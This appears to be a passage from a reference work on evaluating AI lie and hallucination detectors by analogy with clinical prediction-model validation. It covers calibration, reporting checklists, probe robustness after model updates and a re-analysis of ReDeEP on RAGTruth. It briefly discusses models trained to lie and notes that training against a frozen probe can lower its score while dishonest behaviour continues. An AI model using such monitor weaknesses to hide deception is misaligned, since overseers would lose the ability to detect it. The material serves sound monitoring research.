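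The model was already overconfident at the first hospital, where its calibration slope was 0.366, although Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration deteriorated markedly at the second. The average prediction changed far more than the slope, from half the true rate at the first hospital to well above it at the second. The model's second-ranked predictor, a mutation, occurred in 24% of patients at the second hospital and 2% of the internal test group, which probably raised the predictions. The exact values are uncertain because only 14 patients in the internal test group and 18 at the second hospital had the outcome.

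### Correcting a score for a new base rate

When only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, set it out for clinical models, which developers often train on data with far more positive cases than a clinic would see. If π₀ is the base rate in the test data and π is the base rate where people will use the model, then

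new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

Suppose a lie detector is well calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are lies. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that an output is a lie are 9 to 1. If only 1% of outputs are lies in use, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The corrected odds for the same score are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, so a reviewer would expect one lie in every twelve outputs with that score, or about 8%. An output would need an original score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance of being a lie.

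On the log-odds scale, this correction adds the same number to every score, here ln(1/99), or about −4.6. It changes the intercept but not the slope or the ranking. Smaller changes matter too. If a new version of a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers instead of 10%, a score that used to mean a 50% chance of hallucination now means about 32%.

The formula assumes label shift, in which the mix of positive and negative cases changes but each kind looks the same as before. For a detector, this means that lies and honest answers must each have the same distribution of scores in use as in the test set. That's a strong assumption if the test lies came from instructions to lie and the lies in use did not.

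The assumption failed for a heart disease model that Van Calster and colleagues describe. Its developers fitted it on patients of whom 31% had blocked coronary arteries, and other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The base-rate formula would have multiplied every patient's predicted odds by about 1.75. But the model was already overestimating risk in Innsbruck (intercept −1.04, slope 0.63), so the correction would have made it worse. In the thyroid study, the base rate was about 15% at both hospitals, so the formula would have changed almost nothing.

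### Updating a model, and finding the cause first

If researchers have outcomes from the new setting, they can adjust the model itself. The methods range from changing one number to starting again.

| Update | What changes | What it can correct | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | a | Risks that are too high or too low overall | None |
| Intercept and slope | a and b | Also risks that are too extreme or too cautious | None, if b is positive |
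| Refit | The weight of every predictor | Changed associations between predictors and outcome | Can change it |
| Retrain | Possibly the predictors and the type of model as well | Also missing predictors or an unsuitable method | Can change it |

The larger updates need more data, because re-estimating every weight from a small sample causes the same overfitting that validation is meant to detect. In Innsbruck, with 4,888 patients, refitting the heart disease model improved its calibration.

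*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues against making any of these changes before finding out why the predictions are wrong. In its hypothetical example, a cancer recurrence model from Hospital A is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital A's method is the common one, most other hospitals would do better with the original model. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too.

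One of their real cases is a prostate cancer model developed from a screening trial that recorded every patient's family history. Ordinary clinical records tend to mention a relative's cancer only if it was serious, so family history predicts more in those records than it did in the trial. Anyone who knows this can predict where the model will fail without testing it at each hospital, which is part of their argument against purely local recalibration. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, where the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues recommend would be hard to carry out.

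Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent some of the events it predicts, its predictions will look too high. Recalibrating on those outcomes would lower the predicted risk of the patients the warnings had helped.

Still, an investigation takes time, and a badly miscalibrated model can do harm in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 40% risk of a heart attack who is told it is 2% and forgoes treatment. They accept that researchers may have to act when they only partly understand the cause. A temporary intercept shift seems reasonable when the error is large and the cause is likely to last, provided the investigation continues.

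The same caution applies to hallucination detectors. If a detector suddenly seems to raise too many false alarms, the monitored model may have become more accurate, or the team may have switched to a more lenient judge for labelling answers. Recalibration would bring the detector's predicted probabilities back in line with the labels in both cases, but in the second it would only fit the detector to the new judge.

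### Frozen detectors and refitted recipes

When people use a monitored model for a new task, the base rate and the kinds of falsehood can both change, much as the mix of cases changes for a clinical model when a hospital starts to admit different patients. But developers also change the monitored model itself when they release a new version, fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or compress it to make it cheaper to run. For an activation probe, this resembles a laboratory replacing all its instruments at once, because every number the probe uses as a predictor may now mean something slightly different.

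Researchers can test a detector after such a change in two ways. They can apply it to the changed model without altering its weights, which shows whether a company could keep using its detector as it is after an update. Or they can refit it with the same training method on new labelled examples from the changed model, which shows whether the method still works for someone who has those labels. Only the first test corresponds to external validation in medicine.

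*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests both frozen and refitted probes on the same model. The probes detected information the model held about the contents of its prompt. As the model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the performance of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A paper reporting only the refitted result would have shown about half the loss that a user of the frozen probe would have experienced.

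A frozen probe can also become miscalibrated while its AUROC stays the same. A logistic probe calculates the log odds w · x + c, where x is the list of activations, w the weights and c a constant. If an update adds the same vector v to the activations for every text, each score changes by w · v. The ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the detector now raises too many or too few alarms at its old threshold. This is the same kind of error as the overestimation in the veterans' hospitals, and subtracting w · v from c would correct it.

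### Probes after model updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the most systematic test of frozen probes so far. It covers two fairly small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four kinds of probe. One detected harmful requests, one detected personal information, one detected high-stakes situations, and one separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Duan trained the probes at six layers, froze them, and applied them after twelve kinds of update. These updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

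| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Many of the tests use the same model and data with a different layer or random sample, so 43% is not the chance that an independently built detector would fail. But the difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large, and it appeared in both models. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, compared with 8% for probes that detect unsafe requests.

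A single round of fine-tuning often damaged a probe's ranking, whereas the kidney models' ranking held for nine years. The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed, though. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without retraining them, by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, learning a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient criterion under which a probe had to regain half its loss or reach an AUROC of 0.70. The probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original levels.

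Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports much better results for frozen probes. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model (one fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model). The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the original set of requests. This is partly because a probe along the old direction still captures a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups after a rotation by an angle θ, and the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept an even larger share of the separation than cos θ.

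The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. Duan also used it for the probe that survived updates best. Some distinctions may be more stable than others, and it isn't clear whether truthfulness is one of the stable ones.

Where a probe takes its activations also seems to matter. Most of Duan's probes used the end of the user's prompt. In a comparison of only 12 cases, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that detect a text's authorship. Those probes changed little between base and post-trained models at positions within the text, but transferred only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. Many lie detectors use activations from the answer,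 so they may also transfer less well.

There is little direct evidence on truth and lies, but *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) comes close. It describes truth probes for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B with AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out data. The researchers froze these probes and applied them to fine-tuned versions of the models to measure what those versions believed. But if a frozen probe scores a statement lower after fine-tuning, the score alone doesn't show whether the model stopped believing the statement or its activations moved relative to the probe. For dishonesty and harmfulness probes, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that fine-tuning against a frozen probe can lower the probe's score while the bad behaviour continues. The UK AI Security Institute studied a different kind of change, using models trained specifically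 to lie.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make frozen probes portable between unrelated models. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. Models with activations of different sizes can all produce a list of angles to the same anchors, so a probe trained on one model's list can be used on another's without new labels. In one test, the probes used the activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question to predict which answer was correct. On two-option science questions, the AUROC was 0.994 on the original model and 0.992 on others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725. The method also held up better than ordinary probes after updates to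 the same model, but it sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model would have worked.

Black-box detectors avoid the problem of shifting activations, but they can still drift, as Pacchiardi and colleagues' uneven results on fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B suggest. Semantic entropy could drift too, since a new version of a model that is more consistent in its mistakes would get lower scores without being more truthful.

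Davis and colleagues recommend updating clinical models when performance starts to change quickly, not only on a fixed yearly schedule. Duan similarly recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantization. This should be easier for a company that runs its own model than for a hospital, because the company knows the date of every update. A customer using another company's model service may not know that the model has changed.

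## TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI: what reporting checklists require

Tan and colleagues published the calibration slope of their thyroid cancer model, so readers can see that its predictions were far too extreme. Many papers omit such details, so medical researchers have developed reporting checklists, which specify what authors should disclose, and appraisal tools, which help readers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy.

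*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a checklist of 27 items, with 52 subitems, for reporting any study that develops or tests a clinical prediction model. Collins and colleagues chose the items through a consensus meeting and two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents. The items are a minimum, and authors who cannot supply one should say so. The checklist doesn't prescribe how to build or test a model, and Collins and colleagues warn that it "is not a quality appraisal tool".

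They also prefer the word "evaluation" to "validation", because in machine learning "validation data" often means the data developers use to tune a model. When a detector paper reports an AUROC on a "validation set", the developers may have used that same AUROC to choose the probe's layer, in which case it is too optimistic.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the matching appraisal tool. It has 34 questions, 16 on building a model and 18 on testing it, which cover participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Assessors use their answers to rate each area, and a single "no" doesn't automatically produce a bad rating. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company develops once but others can test many times. A good test of a badly built model gives a trustworthy result, even if it shows that the model is poor. Risk of bias is the risk that the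 reported performance differs systematically from the true performance in the target population.

Assessors judge applicability separately from risk of bias, by asking whether the participants, predictors and outcome match their intended use. A careful study of lies that models were instructed to tell might have a low risk of bias but be of little use to a company worried about lies that models tell without instruction. PROBAST+AI lets assessors give a low overall risk of bias to a study without external validation if the developers had a large dataset, validated the model internally and did well in the other areas. For a detector, such a rating would support only a claim about the benchmark.

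STARD-AI, a related checklist, also applies to some detector studies. It covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test's results with a reference standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 new or modified items, including some on datasets and on how researchers evaluated the AI test. A guide for dental specialists, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, recommends STARD-AI for a system that finds root fractures on a scan and TRIPOD+AI for one that predicts how treatment will turn out. By that logic, a detector that gives a yes-or-no result resembles a diagnostic test, and one that outputs a probability resembles a prediction model.

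TRIPOD+AI is mainly for models that don't generate text. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to those that do. Its checklist requires researchers to report the language model's name, version and last training date, the prompts, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. For a closed model, they must also give the date they ran it. A detector study always involves at least one language model and often a second one as judge, so these details matter for both. Gallifant and colleagues plan to update the checklist regularly as the technology changes.

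### What the main items mean for a detector

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to describe a model's target population, purpose and intended users. For a detector, that means naming the monitored model and the task, and saying who acts on an alarm and how. An auditor who can read 50 transcripts a week needs a different threshold from a company that blocks suspicious answers automatically. PROBAST+AI includes a question on whether every predictor is available at the time of use.

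Under the items on participants, authors should report where their transcripts came from, which ones they included and how the test data differ from the training data. Assessors using PROBAST+AI also check for data leakage, where information from development gets into the test. If a lie about the capital of Australia is in the training set and a reworded version is in the test set, the detector may have learned only that "Sydney" is a suspicious answer.

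The outcome items are the hardest to satisfy. Authors must define the outcome, explain how and when they assessed it, and describe the assessors if the assessment requires judgement. They should also report any blinding. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI check whether the outcome was determined "without use or knowledge of predictor data". Bias can arise if a labeller sees the detector's score first and is swayed by it, or if the label and the detector draw on the same evidence. For example, if researchers label an answer as a hallucination when repeated answers to the same question disagree, a detector that measures this disagreement would do well whether or not the answers were true.

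TRIPOD+AI also requires authors to justify their sample size. If a detector catches 16 of 20 lies, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Measuring a low false alarm rate requires many honest examples. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 honest transcripts could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%, or 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 honest transcripts.

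TRIPOD+AI requires authors to give their reasons for omitting data. Detector studies have missing data, as clinical studies do, because models refuse to answer, produce text that the software can't parse, or run behind interfaces that withhold token probabilities. Researchers may also drop answers whose labels are unclear. If they start with 1,000 answers and discard the 200 on which the labellers disagreed, the remaining 800 are probably the easier ones, and the AUROC will be higher than a user should expect.

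For calibration, Riley and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. Their example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, which they tested on 38,642 patients. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, almost perfect, but the model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. Plotting only the averages of a few groups of patients would have hidden this, and researchers can choose the groups to make a model look better. If a detector's score isn't a probability, the nearest equivalent to calibration in TRIPOD+AI is the item on how the developers chose any threshold.

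PROBAST+AI includes a question about class imbalance. When developers have trained a model on an artificially balanced dataset because the outcome is rare, assessors ask whether the test data kept the natural proportions. A lie-detection benchmark that is half lies by design does not have natural proportions, so any positive predictive value measured on it needs correcting for the base rate of lies where the detector is used.

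Many of the subgroup items in TRIPOD+AI are about fairness between groups of patients, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity. Others cover differences between hospitals. For a detector, the corresponding groups are kinds of falsehood, tasks, languages and monitored models. Language is also a fairness concern, because a detector that raises more false alarms on answers in Swahili serves Swahili speakers less well.

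Authors should provide the full model, or say what restricts access to it, and state whether their data and code are available. For a probe, the full model includes the weights, the layer and token positions it uses, and the exact version of the monitored model. For a language model used as a judge, it includes the prompt and the model version. An outside team that lacks these details can test only its own reconstruction of the detector.

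### Whether researchers follow the checklists

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* covers 53 studies, which on average met 34% of the reporting requirements. Studies using machine learning met 28%, and those using conventional statistics met 38%. The reviewers scored the machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI and the others against the older TRIPOD, so the gap may be partly due to the newer checklist's extra requirements.

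Averages can also hide which items researchers skip, and these are often the ones that would show whether a model works elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 cancer studies, reports an average adherence of 60%. All 28 studies stated their objectives and defined their outcome, but only 25% addressed class imbalance and 18% addressed differences in performance between settings. Reporting on blinding was poor. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, 64 of 75 studies reported an AUROC, 38 reported calibration and three tested the model prospectively, on patients who arrived after the study began.

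Medical studies of language models have similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that many omitted details of their prompts and few shared code. Of nine studies in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, four shared their code and two had registered a protocol.

There is little evidence that checklists improve reporting. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes a study that checked research abstracts from two 18-month periods against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval for the model's performance, with no increase between the periods, and the share reporting the number of participants fell. The checklist may still have helped, because reporting might have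 been worse without it. Comparing journals that enforce TRIPOD+AI with similar journals that don't would be more informative.

Reviewers have also scored adherence in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare. The scoring tool in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, published online in December 2025) should help by breaking the checklist into 136 elements with fixed scoring rules.

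Poor reporting also limits what an appraisal can show. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies said nothing about leakage, calibration or thresholds. PROBAST+AI ratings would mostly have reflected this missing information rather than evidence of bias.

Complete reporting gives readers the information they need to check a model for faults, but it does not make the model accurate. A paper could satisfy all 52 subitems of TRIPOD+AI and describe a model that performs no better than chance. A poorly reported model may work well, but readers have no good reason to believe that it does.

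### Rules proposed within AI research

AI safety researchers have begun to write rules of their own. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examine research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They argue that many of these studies need stronger evidence for their claims, and they distinguish three levels:

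- Behavioural evidence shows what a model does. It supports claims of the form "in setting S, according to evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p".
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect in a plausible real setting, such as misleading users. If the claim is about an effect on people, the evidence usually has to include people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires researchers to intervene on the suspected cause and test other explanations.

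The level of evidence needed depends on the claim. A good AUROC on a lie benchmark is behavioural evidence, which doesn't by itself support the causal claim that a probe "reads the model's intent to deceive". Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest texts with deceptive-looking features, such as sarcasm, and the probes often wrongly flagged them as deceptive.

Their paper includes a checklist for authors, which overlaps with the clinical items as follows.

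| Clinical item | In the checklist of Gupta and colleagues? |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes, for claims about effects in deployment |
| Outcome definition | Yes, with a list of near misses that the definition excludes |
| Blinded labelling | No |
| Sample size | Yes, including the number of repeated generations |
| Missing data | No |
| Calibration of probabilities | No, though authors must calibrate and report their decision thresholds |
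| Subgroups | Partly: varied test material, but no separate results for each group |
| Availability of model, data and code | No |

The checklist's omission of blinding is serious, because many of these studies rely on labels that require judgement. But the checklist is stronger than TRIPOD+AI on automated judges. It requires authors to compare a judge with human labels and report both how often they agree and the judge's common errors. Gupta and colleagues show why agreement isn't enough. They audited DeceptionBench, a benchmark whose developers reported 97.1% agreement with humans, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. They also rescored a fixed set of answers from models that had become more harmful after narrow fine-tuning, using different settings. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%,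 depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

The checklist also requires negative controls, which are harmless examples that share surface features with the target behaviour. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI has an item for these. The hip fracture model that relied on clues about the scanner shows that they would be useful in medicine too.

A probe audit can go further by changing the input. Suppose every dishonest prompt in a test set contains the word "secret". Researchers can delete the word and see whether the probe still separates lies from honest answers. They also need to delete other words of similar length, because any deletion changes the activations. If the score drops sharply only when "secret" is deleted, the probe was probably detecting the word.

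Researchers can also add the probe's direction to the activations to see whether the model lies more, or remove it to see whether the model lies less. They can then compare the effect with that of a random direction. Clinical checklists don't require this, because a predictor doesn't need to cause the outcome. An order for a blood culture, for example, predicts sepsis without causing it. Gupta and colleagues likewise accept that a probe's direction may be useful for detection even if it fails to change behaviour. It therefore seems right to require these interventions for claims about mechanism but not for claims about detection. The deletion test is worth running in either case, since a detector that depends on one word will fail when people phrase things differently.

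One objection to such rules is that they can delay action. Companies and officials have called for more evidence to put off regulating tobacco and fossil fuels, and waiting for perfect evidence about deceptive AI could be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as settled. This seems reasonable for detectors too. A company can run a weakly tested detector as an extra safeguard, but it shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty.

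### A short checklist for detectors

The checklist below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has endorsed it. It is deliberately short because *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use.

| Item | What authors should report | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Use | What the detector is meant to catch, what it isn't, and who acts on an alarm | TRIPOD+AI, Gupta and colleagues |
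| Language models | Name, version, dates, prompts and settings of the monitored model and any judge | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Test data | Source, selection, differences from the training data, and checks for leakage | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| Labels | The rule, who or what applied it, agreement with human labels, and whether labellers saw the detector's scores or inputs | PROBAST+AI, TRIPOD-LLM |
| Numbers | True positives and negatives by the reference standard, and every exclusion with its reason | TRIPOD+AI |
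| Frozen parts | Whether the weights and threshold were final before the test | Riley and colleagues, extended to thresholds |
| Performance | AUROC, true and false positive rates at the threshold with confidence intervals, and positive predictive value at a realistic base rate | TRIPOD+AI, extended |
| Calibration | A calibration curve if the score is a probability, and otherwise how the authors chose the threshold | TRIPOD+AI |
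| Variation | Separate results for each task, kind of falsehood and monitored model | TRIPOD+AI |
| Controls | False alarms on harmless look-alikes, and results after deleting suspicious cues | Gupta and colleagues, extended |
| Access | Weights, code, prompts and data, or the reason for withholding them | TRIPOD+AI |

As an invented example, take an abstract whose only result is "Our probe detects lies with an AUROC of 0.97." With the checklist in hand, the same team might write:

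"We trained a probe on lies that a model told under instruction and froze its weights and threshold. We tested it on customer-service conversations with the same version of the model. These conversations contained 400 lies that nobody had requested and 4,000 honest answers. The AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.84). The probe caught 45% of the lies and flagged 2% of the honest answers. If one answer in 200 is a lie, about 10% of the answers it flags will be lies."

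A company that handles 10,000 such answers a day could work out from this that its staff would have to check about 220 alarms a day. About 22 of these would be for real lies, and the probe would miss another 28 lies.

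## ReDeEP on RAGTruth: a hallucination detector that learned the task type

ReDeEP, a white-box hallucination detector from 2024, had one of the best published AUROCs on RAGTruth, a benchmark that combines three tasks. Most of that performance disappeared when another team examined each task separately.

### How ReDeEP works

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) designed ReDeEP to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and a language model answers from them. The model can draw on both the documents and the knowledge stored in its weights during training. Sun and colleagues propose that it hallucinates when it relies too little on the documents and too much on stored knowledge. ReDeEP computes a separate score for each kind of reliance.

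The external context score measures how much the model uses the documents. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token of the answer, ReDeEP takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most and averages their final-layer activations. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the new token's activations, so it is high when the model writes something close to those document tokens.

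The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model uses stored knowledge, much of which sits in its feed-forward layers. ReDeEP computes the next-token probabilities the model would give just before and just after such a layer, then measures how far they differ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical. A large difference suggests that the layer added a lot of stored knowledge.

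The hallucination score of a token t is then

H(t) = α × Σ P(t) − β × Σ E(t),

where the first sum adds the knowledge scores P of selected layers and the second adds the context scores E of selected heads. The score of an answer is the average over its tokens. A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text instead of tokens.

Sun and colleagues used labelled data to choose the heads, layers and weights α and β for ReDeEP, separately for each model and dataset, although the method does not train a classifier in the usual way. For LLaMA-3 8B, for example, the token version used three heads and 30 layers on RAGTruth, but one head and one layer on a second dataset, Dolly.

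### What RAGTruth contains

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers, collected by giving 2,965 prompts to each of six language models. The prompts cover three tasks. In question answering, the model answers an everyday question from three retrieved passages. In summarisation, it condenses a news article. In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar from customer reviews and a list of facts in JSON, a format for structured data.

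Two people independently marked the unsupported parts of each answer, and they agreed on whether an answer contained any in 91.8% of cases. Anything the source didn't support counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. Hallucinations appeared in 69% of data-to-text answers, 29% of question-answering answers and 30% of summaries. Some of the difference arises because the annotators counted it as a hallucination if a field such as outdoor seating was empty and the model wrote that the restaurant had none.

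### The re-analysis

Dubanowska and colleagues first calculated the AUROC of ReDeEP's token version separately for each task. They then compared the combined result with that of a rule based only on task type, which predicts a hallucination for every data-to-text answer and for no others.

| AUROC | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, data-to-text | 0.395 | 0.668 | 0.508 |
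| ReDeEP, question answering | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| ReDeEP, summaries | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.559 |
| ReDeEP, all tasks together | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| Task-type rule, all tasks together | 0.712 | 0.809 | 0.708 or 0.728 |

The paper gives two values for the rule on LLaMA-3 8B. For every model, ReDeEP's combined AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task, and the rule comes close to that combined AUROC without using the answer.

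The rule works because hallucination rates differ so much between tasks. Across the corpus, 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The test set has 150 of the model's answers per task, and the published results imply that 123 data-to-text answers, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries contained a hallucination. Flagging every data-to-text answer therefore catches 123 of the 226 answers with hallucinations (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 without (12%). For a rule with only two possible scores, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which here is the mean of 54.4% sensitivity and 87.9% specificity, or 0.712.

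Dubanowska and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's activations at the last token, and it identified the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. This shows that a white-box detector could pick up the task type, but not that ReDeEP does. The low AUROCs within tasks are stronger evidence that it does, although each comes from a small sample. With only 27 supported data-to-text answers, the 95% confidence interval around the AUROC of 0.395 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.52, so ReDeEP may have performed at chance on that task.

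The problem also weakens part of the original case for ReDeEP's mechanism. Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of LLaMA-2 7B's 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. But they pooled answers from all three tasks, so differences between the tasks may partly explain the differences in scores. They also found that disrupting selected heads reduced the likelihood of truthful answers more than disrupting other heads did. This supports the claim that the selected heads help the model use its documents, but it doesn't show that their scores distinguish hallucinated answers from truthful ones.

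Other detectors had this problem too. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on activations, had a combined AUROC of 0.704 on LLaMA-2 7B, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy had 0.714. Neither clearly beat the task-type rule. Plain logistic regression did better than ReDeEP on each of the three tasks, with reported AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.69. Those figures come from the best-performing layer, so they are probably slightly too high.

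### Pooled and within-group AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of answers, one hallucinated and one supported. When researchers pool several tasks, the two answers in a pair often come from different tasks. The pooled figure is a weighted average,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks),

where w is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same task. In the LLaMA-2 7B test set there are 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs, and only 27% of them are from the same task. ReDeEP's results for the three tasks imply that it ranked about 55% of those pairs correctly. To reach 0.732 overall, it must have ranked about 80% of the other pairs correctly, assuming that the same scores lie behind all the published figures.

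The same thing can happen with hospitals or wards. Suppose researchers pool 1,000 patients from an intensive care unit, where 30% die, with 1,000 from a surgical ward, where 1% die. A model that gives every intensive care patient a high score and every surgical patient a low one has an AUROC of 0.78. Within either ward its AUROC is 0.5, and doctors learn nothing new from it. A validation across several sites should therefore report each site separately, as Wong and colleagues did for the revised Epic score at four health systems. It should also include a trivial baseline, such as a model that uses only the site.

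Hallucination rates do differ between tasks, and a company that uses one model for all three should check more of its data-to-text answers. But it doesn't need a detector for that, because it already knows which task each answer belongs to. A task's risk also depends on the model. GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 95% for LLaMA-2 13B.

Newer work still reports results pooled across tasks. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) compares its detector's AUROC of 0.83 on all of RAGTruth with 0.746 for ReDeEP's chunk version. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the new detector is better at finding hallucinations within a task or at telling the tasks apart.

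### From RAGTruth to other datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For LLaMA-2 7B, logistic regression had a reported AUROC on SQuAD of 0.686 when trained on SQuAD, but 0.514 when trained on RAGTruth. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, which resembles SQuAD, gave 0.509. Probes trained on SQuAD did no better on RAGTruth.

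These figures need some caution because the reported AUROC matches the balanced accuracy for several of the trained classifiers, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. If so, a probe whose scores had all risen on the new dataset could get a reported AUROC of 0.5 even if it still ranked the answers well. The AUROCs for SAPLMA (0.552) and ReDeEP (0.516) don't match their balanced accuracies, but they are also close to chance.

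The outcome definition also changed. On RAGTruth, people looked for any unsupported detail, while on SQuAD a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. Some of the drop may come from this difference in labeling, as with the different definitions of sepsis.

Moving ReDeEP's settings between datasets gave a similar result. On LLaMA-3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the AUROC fell only from 0.754 with settings chosen for RAGTruth to 0.723 with settings chosen for Dolly. This drop may be small because even badly chosen settings can separate RAGTruth's three tasks. Choosing new settings for each dataset is a form of model updating, not external validation.

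A separate team at Amazon has since reproduced the published result for the chunk version of ReDeEP. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.747 on LLaMA-2 7B's RAGTruth answers, almost exactly the original figure. On TRIVIA+, their new question-answering dataset with human labels, the AUROC was 0.593 using LLaMA-2 7B and 0.600 using the 13B model.

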